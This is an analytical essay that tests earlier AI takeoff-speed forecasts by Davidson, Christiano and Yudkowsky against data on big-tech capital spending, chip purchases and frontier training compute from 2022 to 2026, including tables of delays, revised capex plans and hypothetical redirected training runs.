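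In Davidson's model, world spending and the largest run's share of it both grow faster after investors "wake up" to AI's potential. This happens when AI could readily automate 6% of the world's mental work, which on his figures would be worth about $3 trillion a year (own calculation). World spending then doubles every three years, a rate he based partly on how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. The largest run's share grows about 3x a year until it reaches a ceiling. He also gives this growth rate as 72%, but on his definition that is only about 2x a year (own calculation).

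Davidson called his treatment of investment "hacky" and left out several delays. He mentioned that either revenue or impressive demonstrations might prompt investors to spend more, but he didn't model the difference between the two.

### How spending compared

Christiano was right that companies would invest heavily before the profits arrived. When Microsoft began raising its forecasts in 2023, AI services added only about one percentage point to Azure's growth. But spending did not rise tenfold in a year. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, one of the fastest-growing measures, rose 3.4-fold from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2024. If the four largest spenders keep to their plans, their capex will have risen about 4.6-fold in the four years to 2026 (own calculations).

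Yudkowsky was right about what triggers a surge in spending. ChatGPT's popularity set off a race to buy chips, although the product was only a small technical advance on what researchers already had. GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without starting such a race, and OpenAI had finished the main training of the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, which didn't start one either. ChatGPT also resembled his exception for products that spread before regulators can act.

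He was less right about the boardroom decision. The large companies took five to thirteen months to respond, and as a group they first changed what they bought. Their total capex didn't rise until 2024.

The spending record fits poorly with AI Impacts' claim that developers would already be using all the hardware worth using. In 2022 the four largest spenders' capital expenditure was about 14 times Nvidia's AI computing revenue from all its customers (own calculation), so these companies could have bought many more AI chips but chose not to. Either they hadn't seen the payoff or they didn't believe in it, and ChatGPT changed that quickly. Investors can therefore come to see an opportunity suddenly even when the technology has improved gradually.

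Events since then fit the argument about guns better. Spending has risen to absorb much of what the companies earn. Platformonomics reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. But most of the effort came after the result, whereas the manufacturers in AI Impacts' argument spend in order to reach it.

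Davidson's model badly underestimated the growth in spending on chips. At his rate for the period after investors wake up, quarterly spending would have risen from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to about $7 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $60 billion (own calculation). One reason may be that AI chips were still a small part of the chip industry, so their makers could take over existing factory capacity without waiting for new plants.

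His condition for investors waking up was also too strict, because spending took off when AI was nowhere near automating $3 trillion of work. A June 2023 Astral Codex Ten post called the model's date for this moment, around 2034, far too conservative, but said it was unclear whether the moment had already passed. The post predicted that investors would wake up gradually, which fits the staggered responses better than a single date does.

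Christiano expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's markup and thereby lower the cost of computing, but chip performance per dollar barely improved between 2023 and mid-2024. He also predicted in the same conversation that an AI boom would bid up the price of inputs, and that forecast held up better.

### How training compute compared

Davidson's forecast for compute was much more accurate than his forecast for spending. His rates imply that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 3.3x to 4.8x a year after investors recognized AI's potential, not counting better algorithms (own calculations). The actual rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 3.9x a year.

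His forecast was right, but for the wrong reasons. He expected world spending to grow slowly and the largest run's share of it to rise rapidly. Instead, world chip spending grew about 2.7x a year and performance per dollar about 1.5x. Together, those rates account for all the growth in the largest run, so its share of the world's chip purchases stayed about the same (own calculation). A forecaster who used Davidson's model with the correct spending figures, but kept his assumption of a rising share, would have predicted that the largest run would grow 8x to 12x a year (own calculation).

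In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a new competitor could produce a big jump by improving faster than everyone else, but bet that it would usually release something when it was close to the existing leaders. xAI fits this prediction well. It grew faster than any established developer and took the record with Grok 3, which was only 10% to 50% above a trend of 4x a year from GPT-4.

Grok 3 looks more like Yudkowsky's jump, however, when compared with the previous record. One new company with enough money trained it using seven to nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra (own calculation). It landed near the trend line only because it followed a long pause.

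Compute for the largest training run took 28 months to grow 24-fold, and no single decision led to anything like a hundredfold increase. This counts against the most dramatic version of Yudkowsky's story, but the compute estimates are too imprecise to rule out a one-time doubling or tripling. The data are therefore consistent with Christiano's smooth growth but don't confirm it.

The supply of chips and power also mattered more than either man suggested in this debate. A response to Davidson under *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* came closer, predicting that a rapid expansion would cause temporary shortages of things that had been plentiful. Advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and grid connections became scarce after 2022.

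### Why the money arrives late

The simplest reason to expect little effect from a burst of spending is that the largest training runs keep growing while companies build. Grok 3 came out about 26 months after ChatGPT. At 4.5x a year, the largest run grows 26-fold in that time, so a company that responded to ChatGPT by planning a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would have finished far behind.

The obstacle is smaller than this suggests, because a late company also benefits from better chips and longer runs. If those together raise compute 2.1x a year, as they have recently, spending only has to supply the remaining growth of about 2.2x. The table shows what happens when a company increases its budget tenfold as soon as a striking result appears and trains its model after a delay (own calculations).

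| Delay | Growth of the frontier | Budget increase needed to keep up | Size of run with ten times the budget, compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.5x | 2.2x | 4.6 times |
| 18 months | 9.5x | 3.2x | 3.2 times |
| 26 months | 26x | 5.3x | 1.9 times |
| 36 months | 91x | 10x | equal |

With a delay of 26 months, a tenfold budget puts the company at 1.9 times the frontier, a lead of about five months of normal growth. With a three-year delay, the advantage disappears. The advantage shrinks with delay because frontier spending roughly doubles every year.

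This argument leaves out that someone has to pay for the frontier to grow. After GPT-4, much of that growth came from xAI, which the boom had financed. When Grok 3 came out, the previous record was only 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. New money can therefore determine where the frontier is even if it arrives late.

The delay spreads the effect of new money over several years, because companies decide to invest at different times and their data centers take different lengths of time to build. A single shock to expectations therefore raises training compute in several smaller steps, which are much harder to see on a chart than one large jump.

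It also gives outsiders time to react. Nvidia published its forecast of surging sales in May 2023, about 21 months before xAI released Grok 3. A regulator who understood the forecast could have used that time to prepare for a much larger model, though without knowing which company would train it.

### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

A second trigger came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers had recently shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve such models. The reported low cost of DeepSeek's model led investors to worry that AI would need fewer chips.

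Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent 22% to 24% more in 2025 than they had indicated early in the year (own calculation), which suggests they did not share that worry. It is harder to show that reasoning models made them spend more. World spending on AI chips rose by 9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2% in the second, then by 19% in the third and 18% in the fourth (own calculations). The speedup in the third quarter fits the delays seen after ChatGPT, but Nvidia was delivering large numbers of its new Blackwell chips at the same time.

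Developers' faster response was to change how they used the chips they already had. By that summer, OpenAI had shifted its effort from a larger main training run to reinforcement learning for GPT-5, so a striking result changed the use of compute within months.

The slower route can't be tested yet. Spending that companies approved because of the events of January 2025 would produce a trained model around March 2027 if it took as long as it did after ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra came out earlier, but OpenAI trained it at a site where construction had begun in 2024, so the site itself wasn't a response to those events.

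### The revised plans of 2026

In 2026 companies were reacting to sales as well as to new models. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier and Azure's had grown 48%. The table uses Platformonomics' records to show how the four largest spenders changed their capex plans for the year, in billions of dollars.

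| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The three companies other than Microsoft raised the midpoint of their combined plans from $505 billion to $560 billion by October, or 11% (own calculation). All four companies' plans appear to have risen by about $80 billion to $100 billion in six months, but part of that increase comes from Microsoft, for which Platformonomics had only an estimate in January and whose July figure reflects a change in how it accounts for leases.

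Even this increase may not be a reaction to the year's revenue. The same three companies exceeded their early plans by twice as much in 2025. They may simply announce low figures in January and raise them later, in which case an 11% revision is weak evidence about what happened in between.

The companies avoided a slowdown. The January total implied that capex would grow about 54% in 2026, compared with 66% in 2025, while the October total implies 73% to 78% (own calculations). Spending had already been growing at close to that pace since 2023. Epoch AI found that first-quarter spending was within 1% of its projection and, based on the trend, expected the five largest companies to spend $770 billion for the year. Revenue seems to have helped them maintain their earlier growth rate, which is a smaller effect than ChatGPT had.

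Christiano's view explains this pattern well. Revenue arrives every quarter, so managers can keep adjusting their budgets as they learn more, whereas a chatbot that surprises everyone in one week gives them less time to adjust.

The October revision shows that supply delays can limit a company's spending even when it has the money and the customers. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

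Investors may also limit spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, partly because its search business had slowed, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Both companies still planned to spend more in 2027, and Platformonomics predicts the four together will probably reach $1 trillion. But a company that already spends more cash than it takes in can't multiply its budget after the next surprise without borrowing heavily or selling shares.

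The money added in July will take time to affect released models. A data center that a company began that month could not produce a released model before December 2027, even if construction and training went as fast as the estimates above assume for 2023 (own calculation). Some commitments will take even longer. Meta is helping to finance data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and its lease payments will not begin until 2028 and 2029.

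### Redirecting the chips already installed

The next reaction could be much faster than the first because companies already have large clusters. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a related situation, in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems as soon as someone develops the software. Existing hardware could also speed up training. A developer that saw a rival's breakthrough might stop its other work, put its chips into one run and release a model within five months.

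The table estimates how large such a run could be. Each run lasts 95 days, like GPT-4's, with chips running at 40% of the H100's standard peak speed. The last column compares the result with the level that growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would reach six weeks after the run ends (own calculations).

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
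| All of OpenAI's, end of 2023 | 103,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.2 times |
| Half of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 times |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 5.7 × 10^27 | 3.3 times |
| The largest single site, May 2026 | 760,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.9 times |
| All five leading developers', end of 2025 | 6,141,000 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 12 times |

OpenAI had 17 times as many chips at the end of 2025 as two years before, but the trend in frontier training compute rose 16-fold over the same period, so the jump OpenAI could make relative to the trend hardly changed. Having more chips allows a larger sudden training run, but that run can exceed the trend by a larger factor only if the number of chips grows faster than the trend.

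The potential jump in training compute is still considerable. OpenAI was already using half of its chips for research, so it could have used them for a large run without turning any customers away. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4 billion (own calculation), a small amount compared with the industry's capital spending. It would have been an almost sixfold increase within five months over Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate.

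OpenAI would have given up three months of the experiments that guide its next models. The training run would also have needed several sites, as Gemini Ultra's did, which would have made it somewhat less efficient. A developer confined to the largest single site could not have beaten the trend.

Taking chips from customers would be harder. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about 10x a year, while the number that the world's chips could serve is growing 3x to 4x. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare. If the estimates are even roughly right, each chip moved to training leaves more customers waiting, and those customers can go to a competitor.

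Contracts are a firmer limit for the cloud companies. Google, for example, can't simply take back chips that its cloud customers have rented. OpenAI and Anthropic are the customers in such contracts. They can reassign the chips they rent without asking anyone to build a new data center, so they could probably move faster than the companies that own the hardware.

Better software could loosen these limits. Meta told investors that it expected to make its AI model Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it succeeded and use of Muse did not grow, Meta could move roughly nine-tenths of the chips serving Muse to other work. But if demand grew as fast as Epoch AI's researchers estimate, the additional use would take up all of those chips.

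Redirecting existing chips is therefore an exception to the slow response seen after ChatGPT, but a limited one. OpenAI could have gained about four and a half months of normal growth by using only its research chips, or about ten months by using all its chips. The five leading developers together could have gained less than two years (own calculations), and only if a government or a merger had made them cooperate. None of them could have repeated the jump the next year without buying more chips.

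These figures cover only training compute. A new technique could make models much more capable without a larger training run, and developers could then use it on millions of already installed chips almost immediately. That is closer to what AI Impacts meant by an overhang, and the response to ChatGPT does not show that such a gain would come slowly.

### How general the lesson is

The delays are the part of this episode most likely to recur. Any company that wants hundreds of thousands of additional chips in one place has to wait for factories, buildings and power, whatever persuaded it to spend. For very large new clusters, it therefore seems reasonable to expect two or three years of warning between a public result and the full effect of the spending that follows.

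That expectation is a poor one for approaches that are still small. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of computing almost at once, so a method that used $300,000 of computing could grow a hundredfold without new chips being ordered. Reinforcement learning grew as fast as it did partly because it started at around 1% of a model's main training compute. Yudkowsky expected the decisive work to come from a neglected approach, and Christiano expected jumps where little money had gone before. They agreed more than they seemed to on this point, but disagreed about whether anything important would remain neglected.

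Companies can also spend before results arrive. Wachter and Wachter treat AI investment as evidence of what the companies expect AI to do for productivity. They calculate that the spending would break even only if productivity soon rose by a factor of about 2.7. Companies that build on such expectations may have their chips in place before the next breakthrough, so they could respond to it without most of the delays that followed ChatGPT. However, those chips would already have raised the frontier for everyone else.

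The evidence that new money leaves the growth of training compute unchanged is much weaker than the evidence for the delays. It comes from one surge and depends on events that could have gone differently. xAI might not have existed, or it might have trained Grok 4 for four months longer. OpenAI might not have found reinforcement learning so useful. Three new records since GPT-4 are too few to show how often such events would cancel out.

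A forecaster should therefore give a steady trend more weight than they would have before ChatGPT, but still assign substantial probability to a run several times larger than the trend predicts. The models of early 2027 will provide the next evidence. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in March 2027, and a run of 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP would be too far above that for errors in the estimates to explain (own calculations).
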